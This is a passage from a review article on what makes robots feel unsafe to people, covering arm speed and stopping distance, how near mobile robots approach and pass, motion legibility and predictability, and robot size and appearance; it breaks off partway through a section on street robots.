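Two of these settings have almost the same time to contact. It is 0.60 seconds for an arm that moves at 0.5 metres per second and stops 0.3 metres away, and 0.56 seconds for one that moves at 0.9 metres per second and stops 0.5 metres away. If people reacted about equally to both, that would support the time explanation. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison but could presumably still make it from their data.

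Some of the times are also very short. With 0.10 seconds left, nobody could have moved out of the way, so the volunteers had to rely on the arm to stop.

Time to contact is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A stopped arm will never reach the person, yet it's hard to believe that people don't mind a machine holding a block 10 centimetres from their face for 10 seconds. These experiments don't rule out time to contact, but they support only an effect of speed and, less precisely, an effect of distance. None of them shows whether people combine the two into a sense of how much time they have.

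### Do the 2010 limits hold for current arms?

Liu and colleagues write that the 2-metre recommendation no longer suits collaborative work, because people and robots now work much closer together. This is a good reason to think factories can't follow the recommendation, but it isn't evidence that people feel comfortable at shorter distances.

Their own experiment doesn't provide that evidence either. Its slowest speed was the maximum that Arai, Kato and Fujita recommended in 2010, and its largest distance was a quarter of their recommended minimum. None of the 36 approaches met both recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been less stressed by one that did.

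Liu and colleagues later tested a motion planner on a different arm. They capped its speed at 0.25 metres per second because the arm couldn't sense collisions. Within 0.45 metres of the person, the cap was 0.2 metres per second. They took that distance from research on how close people stand to each other, not from their skin conductance data. It would also be a mistake to treat these limits as new comfort thresholds.

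Haney and colleagues found in 2025 that faster arms cause more fear, as Kulić and Croft had found with a real arm two decades earlier. The newer result doesn't confirm the numbers, though, because knowing that fear rises with speed isn't enough to set a limit.

The old limits may be too strict for some current arms. Many collaborative arms are lighter than traditional industrial ones and limit the force of a collision. Rubagotti and colleagues report that people felt safer when they had done the task before or had been told about the robot's safety features. Someone who works beside a small, familiar arm every day may be quite comfortable well within 2 metres. But this is a guess, and a proper replication would need to test both the 2010 limits and the shorter distances at which people now work.

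### Why no single speed feels safe

A replication with current arms would still be unlikely to identify a single speed that feels safe. In the experiments so far, people's anxiety and fear rise with speed, with no clear point at which calm turns into stress. Kulić and Croft tested only three speeds, so they were unlikely to find such a point even if it existed. The experiments also can't settle how much anxiety is too much, so someone has to decide that.

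Even the speeds are hard to compare. Kulić and Croft scaled theirs relative to the fastest version of each movement, Liu and colleagues used metres per second, and Haney and colleagues used degrees per second, with 60 as one of their levels. Converting degrees per second into the speed of the arm's tip requires knowing how far the arm reaches. If an arm turns at its base at 60 degrees per second, its tip moves at about 0.52 metres per second with a reach of 0.5 metres, and 1.05 metres per second with a reach of 1 metre. The first speed is close to the 2010 speed limit, and the second is about twice that limit.

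The effect of speed also depends on factors such as distance, path and advance notice. According to Rubagotti and colleagues, Lasota and colleagues concluded in an earlier survey that such interactions make it difficult to give a guideline for any one factor. Yan and Jia noted in 2022 that there was still no comprehensive model of comfort that could handle several factors at once, although in real work it is very unlikely that only one factor varies.

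People also differ a lot. Yan and Jia write that some prefer to work close to a robot and others to keep their distance. In Kulić and Croft's data, more than half of the variation in anxiety was unrelated to the arm's speed or path, and some of that must come from differences between people. The volunteers were also mostly young, averaging 29 in that experiment, so a speed that suited them might not suit an older workforce.

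A factory could still test an arm with the people who will work beside it and find a speed that most of them accept for a particular task. It would have to test again if the arm needed to reach closer to them or if new people joined the team.

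## How near and how fast can a mobile robot come before people feel uneasy?

A worker can step out of a fixed arm's reach, but a mobile robot can come to where people are, as the one in Macau did when it ended up behind a pedestrian. Most research on how near such a robot should come borrows from a theory about people. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), the anthropologist Edward Hall argued that people keep a different distance for each kind of contact, and he divided the space around a person into four zones:

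- intimate, up to 0.45 metres, for embracing or whispering
- personal, 0.45 to 1.2 metres, for talking with friends or waiting in line
- social, 1.2 to 3.6 metres, for talking with business contacts and others one knows less well
- public, beyond 3.6 metres, for speeches and concerts

Hall stressed that the preferred distance also depends on the situation and on culture, according to *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026). The zones may be egg-shaped, elliptical or lopsided rather than circular, according to studies cited in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022). The paper also notes that people who are walking need more room in front of them.

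Psychologists have suggested two reasons why people keep their distance, and *More Than a Feeling*, a study of trust in robots, applies them to robots. People may do it to keep their arousal at a comfortable level, and they may also do it to protect themselves, backing further away from whatever seems more threatening. If they are protecting themselves, the space they leave around a robot partly reflects how afraid they are. But people also stand back out of politeness, or because they have no reason to approach the robot.

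Engineers often assume that people apply the same zones to robots. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* (Karwowski, Szynkiewicz and Niewiadomska-Szynkiewicz, 2024), a review of how robots should move among people, bases perceived safety mostly on proxemics (the study of these distances) and on not frightening people.

### Do people keep human distances from robots?

The broadest test of that assumption is *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?* (Leichtmann and Nitsch, 2020), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 27 studies. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues report that it found small or inconsistent effects for several often-discussed factors, including the person's gender, the robot's general type of appearance, and whether the person or the robot approached. Leichtmann and Nitsch also called for larger studies with a better basis in theory, and for more work on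 surroundings such as crowds.

Leichtmann and Nitsch's review drew on uneven evidence. They got some values by email and estimated others from the figures and text of the original papers. *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction*, a later study of flying robots, cites their review for the field's wide variety of methods and many inconsistent results.

Individual studies differ so widely that any single average would be a poor guide for a designer. Neggers and colleagues cite experiments in which robots had to stay well outside the personal zone, and others in which people let them into the intimate zone. Researchers also disagree on whether people want more room from a robot than from a person. Yamauchi, Tamura and colleagues (2025) write in *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* that people generally do, but the drone study puts the comfortable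 distance at about 1 metre from a stranger and 0.5 to 1 metre from a small humanoid robot.

One experiment gives the assumption limited support. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020), most people stood roughly half a metre from the robot, at about the inner edge of the human personal zone. If they had scaled the zone down to the robot's size, they would have stood between 16 and 42 centimetres away. So they seem to have kept their habitual distance from people, at least in a laboratory where they had nothing to do but deal with the robot.

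### When a robot comes towards someone

The speeds engineers often quote for mobile robots come from Butler and Agah's *Psychological Effects of Behavior Patterns of a Mobile Personal Robot* (2001). In its experiment, people were comfortable with a robot that moved at about 0.25 to 0.4 metres per second, and uncomfortable when it approached them at about 1 metre per second, roughly a slow walking pace. These figures are 25 years old, and they don't show where between 0.4 and 1 metre per second people start to feel uncomfortable.

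Yamauchi and colleagues tested a speed within that gap, driving a wheeled robot at 0.5 metres per second towards 16 students who were walking towards it and had to dodge it. The closest distance between robot and student averaged 0.66 metres. In a further experiment, people were more comfortable when the robot moved out of the way early. But the team had chosen 0.5 metres per second after a preliminary test so that nobody would feel intimidated. The results suggest that this speed was acceptable to students in a laboratory, but they don't show how people would react to a faster robot.

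Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, found that people with experience of robots stayed closer to them. The robot's orientation also affected how much distance people kept.

A robot's gaze can also make people stand further away if they dislike the robot. In *Human-robot proxemics*, Mumm and Mutlu (2011) varied how much a humanoid robot looked at people. Those who disliked it stood further away when it looked at them more, while those who liked it kept the same distance either way. Since a gaze can't injure anyone, the people who moved back were responding to more than the risk of a collision, and reacted as they might to an unpleasant person who stares.

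What people want from a robot may matter more than any of this. In *Come Closer* (2023), an experiment with a robot receptionist, people who interacted with the robot by speech came to within 0.88 metres of it on average, and those who interacted without speech came to within 0.84 metres. People who didn't interact with it stayed 1.79 metres away. People also came closer when the robot had an introverted manner than when it had an extroverted one (0.99 metres against 1.36), but its manner made no difference to those who didn't interact. A passerby is most like the people who didn't interact, though 1.79 metres isn't necessarily the distance at which they would have become uneasy, because they had no reason to go nearer.

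### Passing and overtaking

A robot on a pavement or in a corridor is usually trying to pass people, not approach them. Neggers and colleagues ran two experiments on passing at Eindhoven University of Technology.

In one experiment, 32 people walked down a short corridor while Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, drove past them in the opposite direction at 0.35 metres per second. It passed at nine distances between 50 and 130 centimetres, and after each pass people rated their comfort from 1 to 7. The average rating rose from 4.12 at 50 centimetres to 6.65 at 110. Beyond about 90 centimetres, extra room made no significant difference.

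Neggers and colleagues measured these distances from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person. They calculated that 80 centimetres between centres leaves only about 36 centimetres between edges. The closest pass, at 50 centimetres, must then have left a gap of about 6 centimetres, and people still rated it slightly above the middle of the scale. Anyone who compares distances from different papers has to check whether they were measured between centres or between edges.

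The team described the ratings with this curve:

C = 1 + a · (1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

C is comfort and d is the distance between centres. The constant a sets how high comfort can rise, and σ sets how gradually it rises with distance. Comfort rises steeply at first and then levels off, so there is no clear point at which discomfort begins, just as there is none for the speed of a robot arm. Neggers and colleagues used a comfort rating of 6 as an example of an acceptable level, which gives a distance of 80 centimetres, but they acknowledge that the choice of 6 was arbitrary.

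The order of the trials also affected that figure. Everyone first met the robot at steadily larger distances and then at steadily smaller ones, and they were less comfortable in the second half. The fitted constants imply that comfort reached 6 at about 69 centimetres when the distance increased from one trial to the next, and at about 90 centimetres when it decreased. People may have been comparing each pass with the one before. The 21-centimetre difference from order alone is a good reason not to treat 80 centimetres as a general human threshold.

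The second experiment also varied the robot's speed and tested overtaking. The robot, a plain wheeled machine 121 centimetres tall and 48 wide, passed people head-on at 0.35, 0.8, 1.25 or 1.7 metres per second, or overtook them at 1.25 or 1.7. It did each of these at four distances (60, 80, 100 and 120 centimetres) and on both sides, which made 48 trials per person, mostly in random order. Neggers and colleagues analysed the ratings of 21 people with an average age of 24.

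They reported the size of each effect as eta squared, the share of the total variation in the ratings that is associated with one factor. By a common rule of thumb, 1% is a small effect, 6% is medium and 14% is large.

| What changed | Share of the variation in comfort | When people were less comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 26% | When the robot was closer |
| Speed | 9% | When it was faster |
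| Passing or overtaking | 6% | When it overtook |
| Side of the person | 1% | It depended on whether the robot was passing or overtaking |

Distance therefore mattered about three times as much as speed, but only for the distances and speeds in this experiment. If the slowest robot had been faster, or the closest one further away, the shares would have changed. The shares also don't measure how bad people felt. Average comfort was 5.51 out of 7 for passing and 4.55 for overtaking, so even overtaking was rated a little better than neutral.

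The effect of speed was less tidy than the table suggests. It appeared when the robot passed head-on, and even there the slowest speed broke the pattern. At the smallest distance, people were most comfortable with 0.35 metres per second, but with more than 80 centimetres of room they preferred 0.8. Neggers and colleagues suggest that people may have felt awkward waiting for the slow robot to finish, or may have wondered why a machine that could go much faster was crawling along. (One sentence in the paper has comfort rising with speed, but the statistical test and the conclusion both point the other way.)

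When the robot overtook, its speed made little difference, whether 1.25 or 1.7 metres per second. The short room weakens this evidence, because at 1.25 metres per second the robot often failed to get past and trailed just behind the person instead. People may have disliked the slower robot for lingering and the faster one for its speed, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

The effect of the side may have come from a drift in the robot's path that nobody noticed at the time. The robot drifted about 15 centimetres to its left on each run, so it moved slightly towards people when it passed on their left or overtook on their right, the sides they liked less.

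### From in front, beside and behind

A robot's direction of approach seems to affect how comfortable people are, though direction may not matter between people. The drone study reports that people want about 1 metre from another person, whether that person is in front of them, beside them or behind them. In *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, an earlier study from the Eindhoven team, people standing still were less comfortable when a robot drove past behind them than when it passed in front or to the side. The team used both a humanoid and a non-humanoid robot, so the result doesn't depend on one machine.

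Neggers and colleagues think this is because people can see where a robot in front of them is heading, but have to judge a robot behind them by its sound, which is probably less exact. This would also fit their finding on overtaking. It is a guess, because neither experiment changed how well people could see or hear the robot. A simple test would be to have the robot play a clear sound, or to put up a mirror.

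In *The Influence of Distance and Lateral Offset of Follow Me Robots*, people rated comfort, trust and unobtrusiveness better when a robot followed them at a social distance than at a closer, personal one. They also rated perceived safety better at the social distance, but that difference just missed statistical significance. Following off to one side instead of straight behind affected only how well the robot met people's expectations, and they expected it to be straight behind.

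### Two robot dogs in a flat

The passing and following studies all relied on people's ratings. Gupta and colleagues instead looked for bodily stress, in the experiment with a Spot and a Unitree Go1 walking around 17 seated people. Each person went through eight trials, half with one robot moving and half with both. The robots either walked a route through the flat or searched it. People sat together in half the trials and apart in the rest.

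The team's two main signs of stress were more frequent skin conductance peaks and a less irregular heartbeat pattern. On average across participants, heartbeat patterns became less irregular during the session when peaks became more frequent, and vice versa, as expected if both measures track stress. Much of that agreement may come from the relaxing nature videos at the start and end, when both measures indicated that people were calm.

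Comparing each person's skin responses with their own responses in other trials gave these results:

| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Robots present or nature video | 0.0004 |
| Navigating or searching | 0.016 |
| One robot or two | 0.139 |
| Sitting together or apart | 0.498 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect. The presence of robots clearly had an effect, but adding a second robot showed one only in the pooled data.

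Robots that were navigating caused more stress than robots that were searching. The within-person test gave a p-value of 0.016, but the team did not correct for having made four comparisons. The usual correction would require a value below 0.0125, so the result would narrowly miss significance. The pooled data did show the same difference after correction.

If the difference is real, it complicates the idea that closeness causes stress. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the searching robots spent more time near people, who could get used to them. In that case, a robot that stays close for a while may be easier to bear than one that passes through. The team recorded the robots' positions continuously but left for later the analysis of whether stress varied with distance. The two behaviours may also have differed in other ways, such as noise.

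### Pedestrians who never volunteered

The best evidence from outside the laboratory is an analysis that Wojcikiewicz and colleagues published in August 2026. They used recordings that robots had made while moving among pedestrians in Lausanne, in Seoul and on two American university campuses. Most of the pedestrians were going about their day. The team measured how much space pedestrians left around a robot as they passed it, and compared this with the space people left around each other.

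Pedestrians gave moving robots more room than they gave each other. The difference was largest in the recordings from Austin, Texas, where a Spot and a wheeled robot called Jackal travelled at about 1.5 metres per second. People left up to 23 centimetres of extra room around these robots when few others were nearby. In denser crowds, the extra room shrank to 5 centimetres. At Stanford, where the robot mostly stood still, there was little difference.

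In Lausanne, the robot was Qolo, a standing mobility vehicle with a rider on board, and its speed varied enough to test the effect of speed directly. In uncrowded conditions, the gap people left grew by 0.39 metres for each extra metre per second, so a robot moving at 1 metre per second would get about 20 centimetres more room than one moving at 0.5. When a pedestrian walked faster by the same amount, other people left only about 5 centimetres more. Neggers and colleagues had found no such effect in their laboratory, where people who met a faster robot head-on gave lower ratings but didn't swerve more. Their volunteers had to follow a set path and stay behind a line, so they had less freedom to show how much room they wanted.

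Wojcikiewicz and colleagues take the extra room as a sign that faster robots seem more threatening. That is plausible, but the recordings can't confirm it. The places, robots and crowds all differed between cities. Even in Lausanne, the robot may have sped up because it already had space around it. Sorting the data by crowd density reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

Pedestrians also showed little sign of startle. The team looked for sharp turns and sudden changes of pace, and these looked much the same around robots as around other people. Pedestrians seem to have noticed the robot early and adjusted their path gradually. However, the method would have missed someone frightened by a robot directly behind them, because the team counted a pedestrian as interacting with a robot only if it was within a certain angle of their walking direction.

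The lack of space around a robot in dense crowds is hard to interpret. People who are already squeezed together may stop minding a nearby robot, or they may mind it just as much but have no room to move away. In the second case, a robot could make a whole crowd uneasy without changing anyone's path, and only a questionnaire or a skin sensor would detect it.

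## Does motion that people can predict frighten them less?

People may mind a robot in front of them less than one behind them because they can see where it is heading. If so, a more predictable robot should be less frightening at the same speed and distance. Brosschot and colleagues, cited in *Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2022), give a general psychological reason to expect this. They argue that living things treat uncertain situations as unsafe even when there is no threat.

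Some robot studies also link predictable motion to feeling safer. Rubagotti and colleagues report that Charalambous and colleagues found fluent, predictable motion to be one of the main reasons people trusted an industrial arm not to hurt them. In the experiment by Koert and colleagues, people felt safer when they found the arm's motion predictable and understood why it was responding as it did. But these are associations between people's opinions, and people who already feel safe may be quicker to call a robot predictable, so experiments that change the motion itself are better evidence.

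### Predictable and legible motion

A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what a person expects when they already know its goal, such as which of two cups its arm is reaching for. Motion is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out early from the movement. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) defined both properties mathematically and found that they can conflict.

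One model of predictable robot motion is based on the assumption that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Each path has an inefficiency score, C. Predictability falls as C rises, so the most predictable path to a known goal is the obstacle-free path with the lowest C.

Legibility depends on what an observer would guess partway through the movement. Once the robot's hand has gone from its start S to a point Q, the probability that the observer gives to a goal G is:

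P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) · exp(−[C(S to Q) + V(Q to G) − V(S to G)]) · P(G)

C(S to Q) is the cost of the path so far, and V is the lowest possible cost of getting from one point to another. P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the arm moved, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The part in square brackets is the extra cost of the detour the hand would have made if G were its goal, and G becomes less likely as that cost grows.

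A path's legibility is then the average probability of the true goal along the way:

legibility = Σ f(t) · P(true goal | path up to time t) / Σ f(t)

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement, because any path gives the goal away by the end. (The original has integrals instead of sums.)

In this invented example, two cups are 40 centimetres ahead of the hand, one 30 centimetres to the right and the other 30 to the left. Both are therefore 50 centimetres away, and they seem equally likely targets at first. The hand moves to the right cup in four time steps. To keep the arithmetic simple, the cost is the length of the path in units of 10 centimetres.

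After one step on a straight path, the hand has moved 12.5 centimetres and is 37.5 centimetres from the right cup and 48.0 from the left. It has made no detour if it is going to the right cup (12.5 + 37.5 − 50 = 0), but a detour of 10.5 centimetres if it is going to the left (12.5 + 48.0 − 50). The probability of the right cup is therefore exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−1.05)), or about 0.74.

Now suppose the hand swings wide, first to a point 10 centimetres ahead and 20 to the right, then to 20 ahead and 30 to the right, and then straight forward to the cup. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the first three steps, the two paths compare as follows:

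| | Straight path | Wide path |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right cup after step 1 | 0.741 | 0.935 |
| After step 2 | 0.919 | 0.987 |
| After step 3 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Legibility (weighted average) | 0.841 | 0.962 |
| Length of the whole path | 50 cm | 56.5 cm |

The wide path is more legible because it reveals the goal sooner, but less predictable because it is longer. After the first step, someone who already knew the goal would see the hand 12.5 centimetres to the right of where they expected it. If they were sitting on that side, the hand would also be closer to them than it needed to be.

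In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested exaggerated robot paths on novices. The exaggeration helped people understand the robot better only while the path stayed within a set distance of the expected one. Beyond that limit, the path confused them and they became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

Neither definition covers when a movement starts. Under this model, a straight reach for a cup is about as predictable as motion can be, but it could still startle someone if the arm had been still for a minute and then moved without warning.

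### Making tea with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested how these differences in motion affect people working beside a real robot. The 18 participants were aged 18 to 61, and only five had a technical background. Each filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and gather ingredients from bins of the matching colour.

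Everyone did a practice round and then three rounds of four orders, one round with each kind of motion:

- functional motion, which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything
- predictable motion, which took an efficient path to the cup
- legible motion, which exaggerated the path to make the cup obvious

The functional paths came from a program that searches partly at random, so they tended to twist. The team generated several and chose the least legible one. The main comparison used the third order of each round, when the cups were close together and it was hard to tell which one the robot was reaching for.

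Participants worked out the right cup 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, and were slowest with functional motion. They rated their safety and comfort about the same for legible and predictable motion, and significantly lower for functional motion. Dragan and colleagues were not surprised that legible motion felt no safer than predictable motion, since knowing sooner what a robot is doing does not necessarily make people feel safer.

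Participants showed little sign of fear, even with functional motion. Their main complaint was that they couldn't coordinate with the robot, not that they felt unsafe. Many looked surprised when the arm began to move, and some leaned back or reached around it to put their ingredients on the tray. Others weren't bothered, and participants generally kept working while the arm moved. The team suspected that being in a laboratory had made participants trust the robot too much.

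Unpredictability may not fully explain the lower comfort with functional motion. Every movement lasted the same time, so an arm on a longer, twisting path had to travel faster on average, and people react to speed. The comfort scale was also broad, covering whether people felt safe, whether they expected not to be hit, and whether they believed the robot liked them. The team took no bodily measurements, so nobody knows whether the people who leaned back were also sweating more.

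Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the motion designed to be predictable, although the legible motion was further from the efficient path. Ratings of legibility and predictability correlated at 0.91 across all three kinds of motion. When 16 other people watched videos without having to work out the goal, they picked the predictable motion as the expected one about 70% of the time. People may therefore call a robot predictable just because it was easy to work with, which is another reason to be cautious about Koert and colleagues' association.

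An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this result about legibility. Lichtenthäler and colleagues (2012) studied a robot that crossed a person's path and, according to Akalin and colleagues, found that more legible behaviour went with higher perceived safety. The conflict may be partly a matter of definition, because they also required legible behaviour to meet people's expectations. The situations also differed. To avoid a collision, someone about to cross a robot's path needs to know where it is going, whereas the tea makers' safety didn't depend on which cup the robot was going for. Knowing a robot's goal early may make people feel safer only when the goal affects them.

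### Direct and variable paths

The tea makers had to watch the robot to do their job, while *Directly or on detours?* (Bortot, Born and Bengler, 2013) tested people who also had something else to concentrate on. Its 19 participants did tasks while an industrial arm moved nearby. The tasks included watching the robot and an n-back task, in which people listen to a series of sounds and say whether each matches the one they heard a set number of sounds earlier.

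People reported lower well-being and performed worse when the arm's movements varied unpredictably. Both could improve when the arm moved straight from start to finish. The drop in performance suggests that an unpredictable arm took some of their attention, perhaps because they felt they had to watch it. Such vigilance can be tiring without being frightening. Well-being is also broader than fear, and the published abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much predictable motion helped.

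The recommendation of straight paths seems to conflict with Fujita and colleagues' 2010 suggestion that an arm handing something over quickly should follow a path that isn't straight. The two may be compatible, because a curved path soon becomes familiar, and so predictable, if the arm repeats it every time. This is only a possible explanation, since neither experiment separated the shape of a path from how much it varied.

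### Strange behaviour and loss of control

Akalin and colleagues tested a different kind of unpredictability. Their 27 participants were young adults, 18 of whom had never seen a real robot before. They sat and played a quiz with Pepper, the wheeled humanoid, which asked them four questions in each of five conditions:

- In the baseline condition, it ran the quiz normally.
- To disturb comfort, it made disparaging remarks even about correct answers.
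- To disturb perceived safety, it behaved unpredictably. It announced an error and shut down for 30 seconds, then woke and drove towards the participant with an alarming sound. It stopped about 0.6 metres away, opened and closed its hands twice, and went on with the quiz. Later it rotated its head for no reason.
- To disturb the sense of control, it came to about 0.6 metres, set arithmetic problems and demanded an answer every 1.5 seconds.
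- To disturb trust, it failed to respond to speech and marked correct answers wrong.

After each condition, participants filled in questionnaires. These were the average scores:

| Condition | Perceived safety (1 to 5) | Sense of control (1 to 8) | Trust (0 to 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.70 | 5.30 | 86% |
| Disparaging remarks | 3.34 | 4.25 | 70% |
| Unpredictable behaviour | 3.54 | 5.10 | 74% |
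| Pressure for answers | 2.97 | 2.82 | 68% |
| System failure | 2.90 | 3.98 | 43% |

The robot's unpredictable behaviour barely changed perceived safety, and the difference from baseline was not significant. Pressure for answers and system failure both lowered perceived safety significantly. The robot came equally close in the pressure and unpredictability conditions, so distance can't explain why pressure had the worse effect. One participant said she felt trapped when the robot approached because she had to stay in her seat.

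This result is striking because a robot that starts up and drives at someone with an alarm sounding is much stranger than an arm taking a crooked path to a cup. But it doesn't show that unpredictability is harmless. Akalin and colleagues point out that the odd behaviour was brief and didn't get in the way of the quiz. The robot had also just announced an error, which gave people an explanation for whatever it did next. And each condition lasted three to four minutes, so anyone the robot had startled had time to calm down before rating how they felt.

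The participants wore wristbands that recorded skin conductance and heartbeats, which could have detected a brief reaction. The team discarded the data of 11 people because of poor signal quality and used the rest to train a program to tell high ratings of perceived safety from low ones. This does not show whether people reacted at the moment the robot drove at them.

The low score for system failure may also have had little to do with fear. Half of the perceived safety questionnaire was about the robot, including whether it was reliable, and another item was about feeling in control. A robot that ignores people and marks their correct answers wrong would score badly on these items even if nobody was afraid of it. The pressure condition has a similar problem, because mental arithmetic is stressful even without a robot.

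Still, other research supports the idea that control matters. Pollak and colleagues found lower heart rates when people started a robot arm's operations themselves. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Gualtieri and colleagues in which workers were less stressed when they could change the arm's speed. Choosing the speed also makes the next movement easier to predict, so these experiments can't fully separate control from predictability. Some of the quiz players seemed to want control badly. They pressed the button on their wristbands hoping to affect the robot, one of them seven times.

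### Lights, sounds and announcements

A robot can also reveal what it is about to do without changing its path, for instance with a light, a spoken message or text on a screen. Such signals could reduce fear by telling people where the robot is going, as legible motion does. They could also warn people before the robot starts to move, which neither a straight nor an exaggerated path can do.

Understanding a robot's signal is different from being calmed by it, and recent studies don't always measure both. In an online study, *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot at a crossing, turning, passing or starting to move. The robot gave no signal, one signal, several that agreed or several that conflicted. The signals were expressive movement, lights, text and sound. After each of ten clips, people said what they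 thought the robot would do next, how confident they were and how much they trusted it.

Showing people videos of a robot is a good way to find out which signals they understand, but it can't show whether a signal lowers stress, because nobody watching a video is in the robot's way. A person can also be confident about what a robot will do without being calm. They can be frightened because they are certain it is about to come towards them.

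Older but more direct evidence comes from Arai, Kato and Fujita, who found in 2010 that advance notice of a robot arm's movement reduced mental strain. It is reasonable to expect a light or sound to have a similar effect if it tells people when the robot is about to move. It is less clear that a signal showing only the robot's goal would help, because the tea makers felt no safer when they could identify the cup sooner.

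Heart rate and sweating can vary with how hard it is to coordinate with a robot and how reliable it seems, as well as with fear, according to *Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration*. A signal that made a job easier could therefore lower both without changing how afraid workers were. A better test would have people stand near a robot without doing a task while it made the same movements with a useful signal, a meaningless signal and no signal. If only the useful signal lowered both their skin conductance responses and their reported fear, prediction would be the likely reason.

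Such a test would still leave out people who don't notice the signal or know what it means. A worker can learn that a blue light means the arm is about to move, but a passerby has had no training and can't see a light on a robot behind them. A sound would reach them, but a sudden sound can itself startle people, and so can a light, as may have happened in Macau.

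## Do size and appearance make a robot frightening?

A big or strange-looking robot can make people uneasy even when it stands still and gives no signal. Size and appearance are harder to test than speed because researchers usually need a different robot for each size, and those robots tend to differ in other ways too.

### Taller robots

In the most direct experiment on size, reported in *Effect of the Size Factor on Psychological Threat of a Mobile Robot*, Hiroi and Ito (2009) tested three mobile robots, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 metres tall. Each robot started 3 metres from a man and moved towards him at up to 0.4 metres per second. He pressed a switch to stop it when he felt anxious. Hiroi and Ito measured the remaining distance, then gave him a questionnaire about his anxiety.

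The 19 men tended to stop the taller robots further away and reported the most anxiety about the 1.8-metre one, though some were also anxious about the 0.6-metre robot. The published abstract calls the effect on distance a "tendency" and gives no distances, so it is unclear how much difference height made.

These were mild conditions. A robot moving at 0.4 metres per second needs at least 7.5 seconds to cover 3 metres, so the men could see it coming and had plenty of time to stop it. The experiment therefore measured anxiety rather than startle. The speed was also within the range that people had found comfortable in Butler and Agah's 2001 experiment.

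The three robots had the same speed limit, so speed probably doesn't explain the result. Mass and noise can't be ruled out, because neither appears in the abstract. A taller robot is usually heavier and may be louder, so a man who stopped the tallest robot early could have been reacting to its height, how hard it might hit him or the sound of its motors. Height may also matter mainly when a robot is taller than the person, and a 1.8-metre robot is taller than most people, but three heights are too few to show this.

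A later experiment came closer to isolating size. Hiroi, Ito and colleagues (2015), in *拡張現実感を用いた生活支援ロボットの恐怖感低減手法の評価*, sent a box-shaped mobile robot towards people and used augmented reality to draw a small robot on top of it in three sizes. The real robot underneath presumably weighed and sounded the same each time. Participants answered questions about psychological threat and visibility, and preferred the smallest version. This suggests visible size matters by itself, although preferring a robot isn't the same as being less afraid of it.

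The effect is probably not proportional to height. People in the 2020 experiment on small robots and personal space didn't let smaller robots come proportionally closer, as they would if they reacted only to how much of their view a robot filled. In that case, they would stop a 1.8-metre robot about three times as far away as a 0.6-metre one.

### A small humanoid

*Human motion characteristics in relation to feeling familiar or frightened* (Baddoura and Venture, 2014) reports low fear in a live encounter with NAO, a humanoid robot only 57 centimetres tall. The researchers invited 40 students, in pairs, to fill in a questionnaire about robots, but did not tell them that a robot would deliver it. NAO walked in, bowed, handed each student an envelope, waved goodbye and left, all in about a minute.

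The students rated how frightened they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.6 for those who got the first envelope and 2.45 for those who got the second, even though NAO held on to the second envelope for four seconds before letting go. The standard deviation was about 2 in both groups, so a few students were probably much more frightened than the average.

The more frightened students also waved back at the robot more slowly, with a correlation of −0.66. But only about a third of the students waved, so this result comes from at most 13 people.

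Baddoura and Venture did not test a larger robot for comparison, and the meeting was gentle in other ways. The two students in each pair knew each other, which the researchers expected to ease any stress. The room had a carpet and floor cushions, and the robot's reason for being there was obvious because each envelope was labelled "Questionnaire". People sitting on the floor could also meet NAO face to face, so it was less small relative to them than its height suggests.

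The robot in Macau was closer to the middle of Hiroi and Ito's range. The Asia Business Daily's *It Snuck Up Behind an Elderly Woman* gives its height as about 132 centimetres. That is shorter than most adults, so its size can't fully explain the woman's fright.

Several companies now build humanoids about as tall as an adult. Hiroi and Ito's results give reason to expect that people will be more anxious around these robots than around NAO, but the robots in their experiment moved slowly, and the person they approached had a stop switch. A full-size walking humanoid can also fall on people, so they have good reason to worry about its weight. A useful experiment would have humanoids of the same design but different heights walk past people at the same speed and with similar noise.

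### Humanoids and delivery robots on the street

A survey from November 2026 compared a humanoid with a delivery robot that doesn't look like a person. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Robots in the City*, used an image generator to turn photographs of three streets in Seoul into 18 pictures, by day and at midnight, with the delivery robot, the humanoid or no robot. They showed 25 people pairs of pictures of the same street at the same time of day and asked which looked safer. The participants had to choose one, so someone who saw no difference would pick each picture about half the time.

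They put the same pairs to two AI models, Qwen and Gemma, which answered as invented Korean people. The table compares the human answers with those of invented people of the same gender and age group:

| Choice | People | Simulated, Qwen | Simulated, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot over no robot | 59% | 53% | 48% |
| Humanoid over no robot | 28% | 13% | 37% |
| Humanoid over delivery robot | 24% | 4% | 7% |

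The human respondents therefore didn't object to robots in general. They picked the street with the delivery robot slightly more often (59%) than the one without a robot, but usually avoided the humanoid. With only 25 people, that slight preference could easily be chance. The preference for the delivery robot over the humanoid is much clearer.

Fifteen respondents explained their choices, and they gave several reasons for worrying about the humanoid:

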